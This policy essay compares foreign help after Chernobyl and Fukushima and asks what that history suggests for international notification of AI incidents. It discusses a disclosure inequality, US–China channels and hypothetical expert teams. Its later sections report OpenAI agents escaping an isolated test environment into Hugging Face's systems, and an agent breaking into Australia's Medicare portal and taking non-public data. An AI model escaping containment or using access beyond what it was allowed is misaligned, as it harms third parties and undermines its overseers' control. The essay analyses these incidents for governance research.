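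In September 2026 the Science Council of Japan, the country's national academy, accepted that the radiological impact so far was low. It also said that the government could hardly claim to have built a consensus, according to the Pressian column. The day before the third anniversary of the first release, the national fisheries federation repeated that it opposed any discharge without the understanding of fishermen and the public, as Xinhua reported in *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). Its chairman, Masanobu Sakamoto, complained about lost markets and inadequate government support, problems that laboratory comparisons could not fix.

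## Why some help was accepted and other help refused

In July 2026 Chinese scientists took water samples at Fukushima Daiichi, although their government opposed the discharges and was quarrelling with Japan. In May 1986, eight days after declining the American government's experts, the Soviet Union let Morris Rosen, an American who worked for the IAEA, fly within half a mile of the wrecked reactor. So neither state simply kept out people from rival countries. Side by side, the six episodes look like this:

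| Episode | Sender | Help | Outcome | Who directed it | What the helpers learned | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, first weeks | Western governments, a Swedish agency, German industry, a trading firm | Radiation mapping, doctors, recovery experts, advice on the fire, equipment | Moscow declined the American offer, but asked for advice and tried to buy equipment | Soviet authorities | The graphite was burning and equipment was short | Yes |
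| Hospital No. 6 | Gale's group, through Hammer | Marrow transplants, drugs, machines | Accepted | Soviet hosts, with the visitors guiding the transplants | Patients' injuries and estimated doses | Yes |
| IAEA in 1986 | International agency | A visit, passing on radiation readings, a review meeting | Accepted | The Soviet Union chose the sites and data | A great deal, but not the control-rod fault | Yes |
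| US military in Japan | Allied government | Relief work, pumps, water, aerial pictures | Requested and accepted | Japan led, though sources disagree about command of American troops | Views of the reactors, radiation readings | The earthquake, yes. Japan declared the nuclear emergency that evening |
| American specialists in Tokyo | Allied government | Advice, equipment, fallout maps | Accepted, except for a place in the prime minister's office | Japan, through Hosono's group, though Americans ran the early survey flights | State of the reactors, spread of the fallout | Yes |
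| IAEA in Japan since 2011 | International agency | Monitoring, reviews, water sampling | Accepted | IAEA teams, within limits agreed with Japan | Conditions at the plant, independent measurements | Yes |

The last column hardly varies, so publicity can't explain why one offer was accepted and another refused. Publicity may still have been necessary for accepting help. Neither state accepted help while its accident was secret, but nobody abroad could have offered any then, so these cases don't show whether either would have accepted it. Secrecy also continued after an accident became public. When Moscow declined the American offer, the accident was known, but the Soviet government still had a burning core to conceal, as well as a control-rod fault that some of its engineers knew about.

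### The same need, but a different sender or different terms

The best evidence comes from offers that met the same need, where some were accepted and others refused. The clearest case is from March 2011, when Edano refused to let American experts sit in the prime minister's office. Within about a day of that refusal, Japan asked for American advice on the reactors. The emergency, the experts' skills and their employer were the same, so neither need nor the sender's identity can explain the difference. Edano refused only the location, which would have let the experts watch Kan make decisions. By late March they were meeting regularly with Hosono instead, on Japan's terms.

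The Soviet decisions are harder to compare because the offers differed in several ways. On 30 April Moscow declined American help with measuring radiation, but by 9 May it had agreed to send the IAEA daily readings. Foreigners would have received Soviet radiation data either way, but under the IAEA arrangement Soviet staff took the readings at places their government had chosen, which suggests a concern with control. But the American teams would also have helped Soviet commanders find the fallout, while the IAEA readings mainly helped other countries, and the graphite fire was out by the time Moscow agreed to send them. The offers of doctors from Reagan and Hammer were closer in time, but only Hammer's included transplants.

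### How well each explanation fits

Gaps in the two states' own abilities explain much of the help they sought. Soviet doctors lacked Reisner's technique, and Japan asked for robots and learned from the Americans how to use American airborne detectors. But the Soviet leadership was looking for reliable radiation figures on the day the United States offered to help collect them, and it refused the offer. A gap in ability also doesn't explain why Japan accepted the IAEA's monitoring specialists, because Japan already had plenty of measurements. It lacked figures that people believed, which no government can supply by itself. Moscow had the same problem in 1986. If a lack of credibility counts as a gap, this explanation covers almost everything that either state accepted, but then it is hard to think of any help that would count against it.

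The Soviet Union clearly cared who offered help. It accepted or sought help from a private benefactor, a trade association, a trading firm and an international agency, but took no aid teams from Western governments. However, the note of 30 April appeared to be a circular to all Soviet embassies, so Moscow may have been turning down friendly governments too. Japan also refused its closest ally a place near the prime minister. Nationality seems to have mattered less than whom the visitors worked for. Rosen reported to Blix rather than to Washington, and the Chinese scientists at Fukushima worked within a sampling plan that Japan had agreed with the IAEA.

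In every case of accepted help, the host kept a good deal of control. This pattern fits Edano's decision well but is harder to apply to the American offer of 1986, because in their notes declining it, the Soviets did not mention who would have commanded the teams. Control over the work is also different from control over information. Japan lost much of the second kind when American aircraft mapped the fallout and the United States published the results, but two weeks later it joined the Americans in a larger survey. A government may tolerate some loss of control when the help is good and the helper is an ally.

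Existing contacts mostly affected how quickly help arrived, not whether it was accepted. Hammer had contacts in Moscow going back to Lenin's time, and he got Gale there within days. American bases in Japan were taking in diverted airliners on the first day. But Washington's diplomats could also deliver an offer to Moscow within a day, and Moscow refused it. Japan also had American bases at the time of the Kobe earthquake, yet it did not ask for an aircraft carrier. Hosono's group worked fairly well even though it did not exist before the accident.

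Concern for reputation and commercial interests could lead a government to accept help or to refuse it. On 30 April 1986 the Soviet government defended its reputation for competence by claiming that it had enough resources. By August it needed a reputation for honesty, so it sent 28 specialists to Vienna, but they did not tell the full story about a type of reactor that the government meant to keep running. Japan asked for American military help on the first evening and for IAEA experts four days later, so governments do not always worry first about looking capable and only later about being believed, as the Soviet government seems to have done.

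No single explanation covers every decision. Need best explains the kinds of help the two states wanted. Their choice of helpers, and how close they let those helpers come, depended more on what the helpers would see and whom they would tell.

### Research on refusals after natural disasters

Political scientists have studied aid refusals mainly after earthquakes, storms and floods. Carnegie and Dolan (2020), in *The effects of rejecting aid on recipients’ reputations*, argue that governments refuse help in order to look self-sufficient. In their formal model, a government knows whether it can cope with a disaster, but foreign observers don't. A government that can cope always refuses, because aid would bring it little benefit and some administrative trouble. A government that can't cope may bluff by refusing too. Bluffing pays only if:

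- observers already think the government is probably capable;
- it can afford to go without the aid and to hide its failures;
- it cares enough about its international standing.

The model therefore predicts that very poor states will accept and that ambitious middle-income states will often bluff.

Carnegie and Dolan tested how refusing aid affects a country's reputation in a 2016 online experiment with about 750 people, mostly Americans. All of them read about an earthquake that hit India in 2005, and some also read that India had announced it did not need international aid. Those who read about the announcement rated India's status about three points higher on a 100-point scale and were more confident that it could handle the disaster. The effect on status disappeared when the country was hypothetical. It also disappeared when the readers were Indians, perhaps because they knew more about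 their government's performance.

Carnegie and Dolan then examined 66 natural disasters between 2004 and 2012 that each killed at least 300 people. Governments refused aid after 32 of them, though in five of those cases they later accepted it. Countries with more economic output per death were less likely to accept aid. Countries with large military budgets were also less likely to accept, although this result was weaker in one version of the analysis. The researchers treated military spending as a sign that a state values status, but this measure is debatable because a state with a large army may also have more to hide.

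The Soviet note of 30 April closely resembles the announcement in the experiment, and a superpower could plausibly claim to be self-sufficient. But Carnegie and Dolan count only blanket refusals. They leave out refusals of a single country's aid, which they attribute mostly to hostility between states, and reason that accepting some offers would spoil the signal. By that standard, Moscow spoiled the signal the next day by inviting Gale, and Gorbachev drew more attention to the help by thanking him on television. The theory may explain the note, but not why Moscow chose one sender over another.

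Carnegie and Dolan also appear to have misjudged Japan. They write that it could have used foreign aid in 2011 and "nonetheless chose not to", although it asked for American military support on the first evening and took in 24 foreign rescue teams. *Should the world intervene when a country refuses disaster relief?*, an opinion article in The Hill, says that Japan accepted most of the offers it received. *Donor countries as aid recipients* (Bookmiller and Bookmiller, 2016) calls Japan the top recipient of international aid after the disaster. One doubtful case out of 66 does not necessarily overturn the statistical result. But Carnegie and Dolan use Japan to support their claim that accepting aid embarrasses high-status countries, and Japan's behaviour in 2011 is evidence against that claim.

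Travis Nelson's *Rejecting the gift horse* (2010) uses a broader definition that suits Chernobyl better, counting cases between 1982 and 2006 in which developing states refused some or all foreign aid. Poorer states refused less often, but need was not the only factor. Autocracies were no more likely to refuse than democracies, which is a good reason not to blame the Soviet refusal simply on dictatorship. States that had recently changed regime were especially likely to refuse publicly. That finding helps little here, because Gorbachev had taken over an existing regime and neither the Soviet Union nor Japan was a developing state.

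The number of refusals depends heavily on how refusal is defined. Rosario (2020), in *Humanitarian Disaster Response*, a working paper that was not peer reviewed, looked at prominent disasters over ten years and found no state that had refused all foreign help. Rosario concludes that states accept offers when the political risk is manageable. This explanation fits both nuclear accidents better than a desire to look self-sufficient, because it allows for a state that refuses one helper and accepts another. But without a separate measure of political risk, almost any decision would fit it.

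Leaders may also worry about looking weak at home. *Voter reaction to the government's refusal of natural disaster assistance* reports experiments in Turkey and India in which accepting foreign help improved opinions of the government's performance, but only among opposition voters. Which country offered the help made little difference. If Japanese voters felt the same way, accepting American help carried little political risk, though they might have felt differently about foreigners in the prime minister's office.

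Administrative failures may explain some refusals. A University of Edinburgh dissertation, *Humanitarian Aid Rejection during Disasters*, describes a 2020 study by Dany, which found that bureaucratic obstacles kept democracies from accepting aid. Carnegie and Dolan say they found no evidence of this in their cases. Kobe, which falls outside their period, fits Dany's explanation well.

### Whether a state has a duty to accept

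Under international law, foreign help requires the affected state's consent, but the state is not entirely free to refuse. *Arbitrary Withholding of Consent to Humanitarian Assistance in Situations of Disaster* (2015) finds no single treaty on the subject, but it finds that narrower treaties and non-binding texts share the standard that a state may not withhold consent arbitrarily. Whether a refusal is arbitrary depends on the state's reasons and on who judges them.

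The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that proposes rules to the UN General Assembly, adopted the same standard in its *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016). The articles cover disasters caused by people as well as natural ones, so they would probably apply to an accident like Chernobyl, which displaced more than 100,000 people. They also include a duty to seek help. An earlier United Nations draft applied this duty to a state "to the extent that a disaster exceeds its national response capacity".

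These articles did not exist in 1986, and they are not a treaty. Even if they had been in force, they might not have changed the Soviet answer. Moscow replied to the American offer within about a day and gave a reason. To call the refusal arbitrary, other governments would have had to show that the Soviet Union could not meet its people's needs, and they had very little information about conditions around the plant. A state that conceals the scale of an accident makes it harder for others to prove that it needs help. The rule against arbitrary refusal would hardly have affected Edano's decision, because Japan accepted the same experts' advice through the embassy.

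Pressure can matter more than law. In 2008 Cyclone Nargis killed as many as 140,000 people in Myanmar, and the military government put conditions on foreign aid. Allan and O'Donnell's *An Offer You Cannot Refuse?* (2013) describes the widespread condemnation that followed. Some critics invoked the Responsibility to Protect, the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Carnegie and Dolan say the government feared an invasion. It eventually accepted limited aid but insisted on controlling its distribution.

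States may soon have firmer rules. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to hold a conference in early 2027 to negotiate a binding treaty based on the commission's articles, according to the United Nations.

### Armenia, the Kursk and Hurricane Katrina

On 7 December 1988 an earthquake in Armenia, then a Soviet republic, killed about 25,000 people. The Soviet Union accepted rescuers, doctors and supplies from dozens of countries. The American government was among the donors, for the first time since the 1940s. So under Gorbachev, who had also led the country during Chernobyl, the Soviet Union did not always refuse help from a rival government.

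Relations with Washington were much warmer than at the time of Chernobyl, Gorbachev's policy of openness had gone further, and the survivors needed far more help than Soviet crews could give. The foreign rescuers saw that many modern apartment blocks had collapsed through poor construction, so embarrassment alone evidently wasn't enough to make Moscow refuse help. But the rescuers had no secret technology to look at, so it is hard to say how much of the change in Moscow's response was due to better relations.

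Russia's handling of the *Kursk* accident suggests that secret technology does affect whether a state accepts help. On 12 August 2000 explosions sank the *Kursk*, a nuclear-powered missile submarine, in the Barents Sea with 118 men aboard. The navy announced the accident two days later. Britain and Norway offered help, but Russia accepted only on 16 August, after its own rescue craft had repeatedly failed to attach to the escape hatch. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on 21 August and found the compartment flooded. At least 23 men had survived the explosions, but probably only for some hours, so accepting help sooner might not have saved them.

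When Russia hesitated to accept help with the *Kursk*, the accident was already public and the need was obvious. But Britain and Norway belonged to NATO, so Russia may have been suspicious of the helpers as well as protective of the submarine. The next year it hired Dutch companies to raise the wreck, much as Soviet officials had turned to a Hamburg trading firm in 1986. In 2005, when a small Russian submarine became trapped off Kamchatka, the navy quickly asked for foreign help, perhaps partly because it had been criticized over the *Kursk*, and a British underwater vehicle freed the crew.

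The United States was the world's largest aid donor when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. More than 150 countries and international organisations offered help, according to Bookmiller and Bookmiller, but Washington had few procedures for receiving it. In earlier disasters it had directed foreign donors to charities such as the Red Cross. Under the 2004 national plan, the State Department was to coordinate offers and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was to accept and manage the aid. One American official said that FEMA's managers had expected to use foreign aid only under martial law. British military rations ended up in a warehouse because American rules barred the beef in them.

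The United States accepted much help from friendly governments, but it did not take up Cuba's offer of doctors or an Iranian offer of oil that was tied to lifting sanctions. The sender mattered here too, but much of the trouble resembled Kobe, where offers had stalled between government departments. A customs rule can block help even from a close ally, as it did with the British rations. An outsider who saw only a list of accepted and refused offers might easily mistake such a case for a political decision.

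### What two accidents can't settle

Chernobyl and Fukushima are natural examples of foreign help because both governments accepted some. They can show what kinds of help a state will take, but they are poor evidence of how often a state will take any. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plant in the Urals. The Soviet government did not publicly admit it until 1989, and there is no sign that it sought foreign help. A study of all serious nuclear accidents would have to include that explosion, and might find that publicity matters much more than comparing Chernobyl and Fukushima can show.

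The explanations also tend to overlap. Gale had a rare skill and a patron the Soviet leaders knew. He also came privately, worked under supervision and saw patients rather than fallout. Any of these might have persuaded Moscow to let him in. With six explanations and only six episodes, no statistical method could separate the explanations. The episodes also affected one another. For example, inviting Gale may have been more attractive because Moscow had just turned down Reagan.

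Most of the evidence about motives comes from public statements and from people with an interest in the answer. The Soviet minutes of 29 and 30 April contain no discussion of the American offer. Edano gave his reason more than a year later, to a parliamentary commission investigating his government. Hammer and Gale had reputations to protect, as did many of the American officials who described the work in Japan. Governments that decline help also have diplomatic reasons to say they can manage, even when their real objection is to the sender, the terms or the paperwork.

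## What the two accidents suggest about a frontier AI state

A promise of help can persuade a government to report an AI incident early only if the government wants the help enough to give up a secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and officials proposed several ways to notify other countries of dangerous AI incidents, but few of the proposals offer the reporting government anything in return.

### Proposals for notice, and for help

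The proposal closest to early notice between frontier AI states is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson and Koh wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The paper proposes a dedicated line between civilian agencies in Washington and Beijing for urgent events, such as an AI system malfunction or a theft of model weights. (Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.) The channel would not cover slow-building problems or clearly hostile acts by a state.

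The channel would also be voluntary and carry only technical information. Karson and Koh say a major American worry is that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements between the two countries. They think the best protection is for both governments to see the channel as useful in itself. This is also a reason not to promise compute, because a reward would give the two sides something to haggle over before any incident happened.

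Karson and Koh draw on experience with nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and public health, but mention neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima. Other proposals refer to the nuclear accidents indirectly:

- *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists the 1986 convention on notification among its references.
- *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the same convention in a note, along with treaties on aviation, shipping, tobacco and climate change.
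- *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a report on Chernobyl's effects on health, the environment and society.

The convention is a sensible precedent for a duty to notify, but it is no evidence that help produces notice.

Compute and other resources are mostly proposed as a reward for joining an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share AI resources and technology with states that sign, and describes this as likely to attract states that are not at the forefront. It also cites a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that leading states might like the idea because it could give them a larger share of the world market. Under these proposals the leading state would give help, whereas in the bargain for early notice it would receive it. That bargain seems to have much less published support than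 notice alone.

### A simple inequality

The choice that a government faces while an incident is still secret can be written as an inequality. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. The state does better by reporting early if

A + pL > C

where

- A is the value of the help available only to states that report;
- p is the chance that others will find out anyway;
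- L is the extra loss from being caught concealing, compared with a secret that holds (it includes the embarrassment of the incident itself, which also comes out);
- C is the cost of disclosure.

A state ends up with A − C if it reports and, on average, −pL if it conceals, because it then loses L with probability p. Reporting is better when A − C is greater than −pL, which is the same inequality rearranged.

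Suppose that disclosure costs 60, in arbitrary units, and being caught costs 100. The help then has to be worth the following:

| Chance of being found out (p) | Expected loss from concealing (pL) | Help needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | More than 50 |
| 0.3 | 30 | More than 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | More than 10 |
| 0.9 | 90 | None |

Without foreign help, the state should report rather than conceal once p rises above 0.6. If foreigners promise help worth 20, it should report once p rises above 0.4. So the promise changes the decision only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

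When Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986, p was close to 1, because Swedish instruments had already picked up the radioactivity. Being caught in a longer silence would almost certainly have hurt Moscow more than a few lines from TASS, so it had good reason to speak even if A was zero. We can therefore learn very little from the announcement about what a promise of help could have done. Fukushima is no better as a test, since the whole world knew about the earthquake and tsunami, and Japan says it sent its first report before the IAEA's first offer arrived.

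On 27 April, the day before the announcement, no foreign government knew about the accident, so none had offered help. But the cloud had already reached Lithuania, so the true value of p must have been high, and Moscow still kept quiet. Perhaps the leaders misjudged the risk of detection, or perhaps they valued a day or two of delay for its own sake. The inequality leaves out delay because it treats reporting as a single decision, while a government can decide every few hours to wait longer.

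A is also hard to make large, because it counts only the help a state would lose by concealing an accident. In 1986 the United States offered experts to the Soviet Union even though the Soviet government had hidden the Chernobyl accident for more than two days. If helpers come anyway once the truth is out, a state loses little help by waiting to disclose. To make A large, helpers would have to threaten to stay away if the host government lied about a dangerous AI incident. Few governments would believe that threat, since an uncontrolled AI system might harm the helpers too.

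Other governments can also change the other terms of the inequality. Reducing what a state loses through disclosure by 20 has the same effect as offering help worth 20. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does something like this for companies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the code gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Governments could give each other a similar assurance, which would cost far less than a data centre.

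### How AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents

Chernobyl's neighbours could measure the fallout, but an AI incident may leave nothing comparable for other countries to detect. If an AI system attacks computers abroad, the victims may notice. But if a developer loses control of a system inside its own data centre, or a thief copies the system's weights, there may be no sign outside the company. This makes p much lower than it was in April 1986, at least at first.

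Some proposals would raise it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on each country's own intelligence-gathering, protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours. These measures are aimed mainly at hidden chips and forbidden training, but a government that expected inspectors would also find it harder to hide an accident. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a host government or cloud provider can be expected to spot violations sooner than an international inspector, so failing to report one could suggest complicity. Treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity would raise L, but it might also make a government that discovered a violation late more afraid to admit it.

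Foreign experts could also take more from an AI developer than from a nuclear plant. A foreign engineer at Chernobyl might have learned something embarrassing about the RBMK. A visitor to an AI developer could copy the model weights onto a storage device, or learn how the developer trains its models, which might help a competitor catch up. A frontier AI state that let in foreign experts would therefore risk its lead over its rivals as well as its reputation, which makes C higher.

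The foreign experts best qualified to help with an AI accident may be the least welcome. In 1986 Soviet diplomats could ask Sweden and West Germany about burning graphite, and in 2011 Japan could turn to the United States, an ally that knew its reactors. Most developers of the most capable AI systems are in the United States or China, so if a Chinese frontier model failed, the foreigners who best understood the problem might work for American companies. The United States has more choice because it could also ask friendly countries for specialists, though those specialists might have less experience with the largest systems.

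Governments may also lack the facts, as Japanese ministries did when dealing with TEPCO at Fukushima. AI developers have the logs and the weights, and they employ most of the people who understand them. Karson and Koh admit that domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped in both countries, though they think a channel is worth starting anyway. A government can't decide whether to tell a rival about an incident it hasn't heard of, so a promise to the state may need to come with something that persuades the company to tell the government first.

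There may also be less time to respond. The release at Chernobyl lasted more than a week, but someone who stole model weights could send copies around the world within hours. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that governments escalate some events, including the theft of weights, a developer losing control of its AI, and AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, before anyone has confirmed harm. Helpers who wait until after such an event to negotiate their terms of access will probably arrive too late.

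### What a frontier AI state would lack

It would be strange to offer compute to a state that leads in AI, because it already has so much. An American government dealing with a dangerous AI system would be more likely to want to switch computers off than to borrow more. It might want spare capacity if it had to shut down data centres that ordinary services depended on, but American companies could supply most of that.

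China is a better candidate because American export controls limit its access to the best chips, but those controls also make the offer hard to believe. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under an American licence. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government that works this hard to keep compute from a rival is unlikely to promise it as a reward for an accident. It could cut off rented capacity after the emergency, but it couldn't undo any training the rival had already done on those chips.

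A leading AI state is more likely to lack the cooperation of foreign network operators. If copies of a model developed there were running on servers in a dozen countries, the state could not lawfully search or disconnect most of those servers. However much compute it had at home, it would need cloud companies and authorities abroad to find the copies, preserve the records and shut the machines down.

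A country with excellent AI researchers may also lack forensic specialists, because working out why an AI system behaved as it did, and whether it left anything behind, is different from building one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that organisations learn about AI failures and how to respond to them in isolation, and share the lessons inconsistently, if at all. It ranks better sharing of such information second in importance on its agenda for AI security. A foreign team might have dealt with a similar incident even if the host had not.

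The hardest thing for a state to supply is a finding that others believe. A government that announced it had regained control of an AI system would be doubted, especially by a rival, as Japan was over its radiation measurements. No AI agency has the IAEA's standing to settle such doubts, and the United States would oppose a new one. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He is more open to arrangements with Beijing, and told Fox News that he and President Xi would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

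### Two hypothetical offers

Suppose a developer in a frontier AI state loses control of a model, and the state's main rival offers to send twenty of its best engineers to the data centre. They know the technology and could start work at once. They would also see the hardware, the monitoring tools and perhaps the model itself, and they would report to their own government. In terms of the inequality, the host might gain 40 from their work and lose 50 from the secrets they saw. The host would refuse, so the offer adds nothing to A, however skilled the engineers are.

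Now suppose the two governments have agreed on a list of named specialists before anything goes wrong, including some from third countries. After an incident, the host picks four of them. They work on its computers under its direction, with copies of the relevant logs but no access to the weights, and both governments agree in advance on what the specialists may publish. This help might be worth only 25, but if the secrets at risk are worth 5, its net value is still 20, which is enough to change the decision in the middle of the example's range.

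The second offer is closer to what Moscow and Tokyo accepted, since both cared a good deal about what their visitors would see and whom they would tell. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains a partial model for the list, because it requires member states to tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could provide. Rival states could also develop common methods in advance without opening their laboratories. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests standard ways of reporting incidents, and frameworks for protecting model weights that states could share without revealing the weights or a developer's own security measures.

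Experts who see only what the host shows them can be wrong, though, as the IAEA's advisers were about Chernobyl in 1986. Specialists given only selected logs might wrongly clear an AI system. The terms that make their help acceptable also make their finding less convincing, so the two governments would have to decide beforehand how much access is enough. They could also let the experts say publicly what they had asked for and not received.

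### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents in 2026 offer a partial test of these ideas. Both concern OpenAI, a company rather than a state. A company answers to courts, regulators and customers, and can't refuse outsiders on grounds of sovereignty.

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later let two American organisations examine the attack: METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

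So OpenAI admitted outside examiners when it had good reason to want a credible account. This looks much more like admitting the named experts than admitting the rival's engineers. But the victim had already made the attack public, so p was about as high as it had been for Moscow on 28 April. Both organisations were also from OpenAI's own country. The case suggests that a developer will accept an outside examination after exposure, but it can't show that the prospect of an examination would make a developer speak sooner, or that a government would admit foreigners.

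The other incident is a better test of early notice, because the victim had noticed nothing. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The main dates come from documents released by the Australian government and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

- 19 June: the agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
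- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff see the email.
- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office hears about it.

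(National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* dates the break-in to 18 July, but the documents and most other reports put it in June.)

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. That may be true, but any government could use the same excuse, since there is always something left to check. Australia was also responsible for part of the delay, because the agency took nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office.

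OpenAI reported the break-in even though nobody had offered it anything for doing so. It had found the break-in during a review of its models' misbehaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. With so much attention on the company, getting caught hiding another incident could have damaged it badly. Admitting this one was probably less damaging, because the agent had not reached any patient records, though Albanese later said that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. In the inequality, a large L may have been enough to make OpenAI report without a promise of help, but it didn't make OpenAI report early.

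Unexpectedly, OpenAI also offered to help the Australians by briefing them and supplying evidence. The Australians did not clearly understand what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Services Australia searched its own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI said. Each side held records the other needed, which supports the view that a frontier AI state would want cooperation from network operators abroad and would have to tell them a lot to get it.

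The Australian government was not eager to share what it had been told. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A rival government that received a warning might also prefer to keep it quiet, for better or worse. Disclosure would then do less harm to the state that gave the warning.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

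The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

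On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

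This is the only one of the year's developments that involves two frontier AI states. In the public descriptions, it is a channel for giving notice, with no promise of compute or experts. The two governments evidently thought it worth having without such a promise, which is a point in favour of Karson and Koh's modest design. But it is easier to agree to set up a channel than to use it to admit that a model made in your own country is out of control.

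Earlier lines between Beijing and Washington have a poor record. Karson and Koh say calls on the hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between American and Chinese aircraft in 2001. Calls on the two militaries' telephone link need 48 hours' notice. The new channel grew out of trade talks led by Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. That origin gives it senior backing but ties it to a relationship that regularly breaks down over tariffs and chips. Routine use between technical staff would probably protect it better, much as regular meetings kept Hosono's group working in Tokyo.

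### The reply from supporters of assistance

People who still favour assistance as an inducement have a good answer to much of this. Chernobyl and Fukushima can't refute their view, because both governments acted when detection was certain or nearly so, and AI incidents are easier to hide. When p, the chance of detection, is low, fear of being caught does little to encourage disclosure, so something else has to outweigh what the state loses by disclosing. In the example, a state with a 10 percent chance of being found out needs help worth more than 50. That is a lot, but more monitoring of the kind that detected Chernobyl's fallout in Sweden would not expose such a state.

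They can also leave compute out of the offer and provide help that works only if the state reports. For example, foreign network operators can't search for a stolen model unless somebody tells them what to look for. A state that conceals the theft can't get this help, so nobody has to threaten to withhold it. This avoids the problem with the American offer of 1986, which was open to the Soviet Union whether or not it had been honest. A standing arrangement might also strengthen officials who already want to disclose an incident. At the Politburo session on 28 April 1986, Dobrynin could argue only that the Americans would find out anyway. With an agreed procedure and a list of acceptable experts, someone in his position could also have said what the country would gain by disclosing.

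This reply works best for incidents that have already spread abroad or soon will. Foreigners are also most likely to discover these incidents themselves, so the host may often have reported them without the promise. The promise could still bring the report forward by a few days, which could matter a great deal if a model has been stolen. If an incident stays inside one laboratory, foreign operators have nothing to search, and the host would have to want outside forensics or a believable finding enough to reveal a secret it might otherwise keep. Neither accident provides an example of a government doing that.
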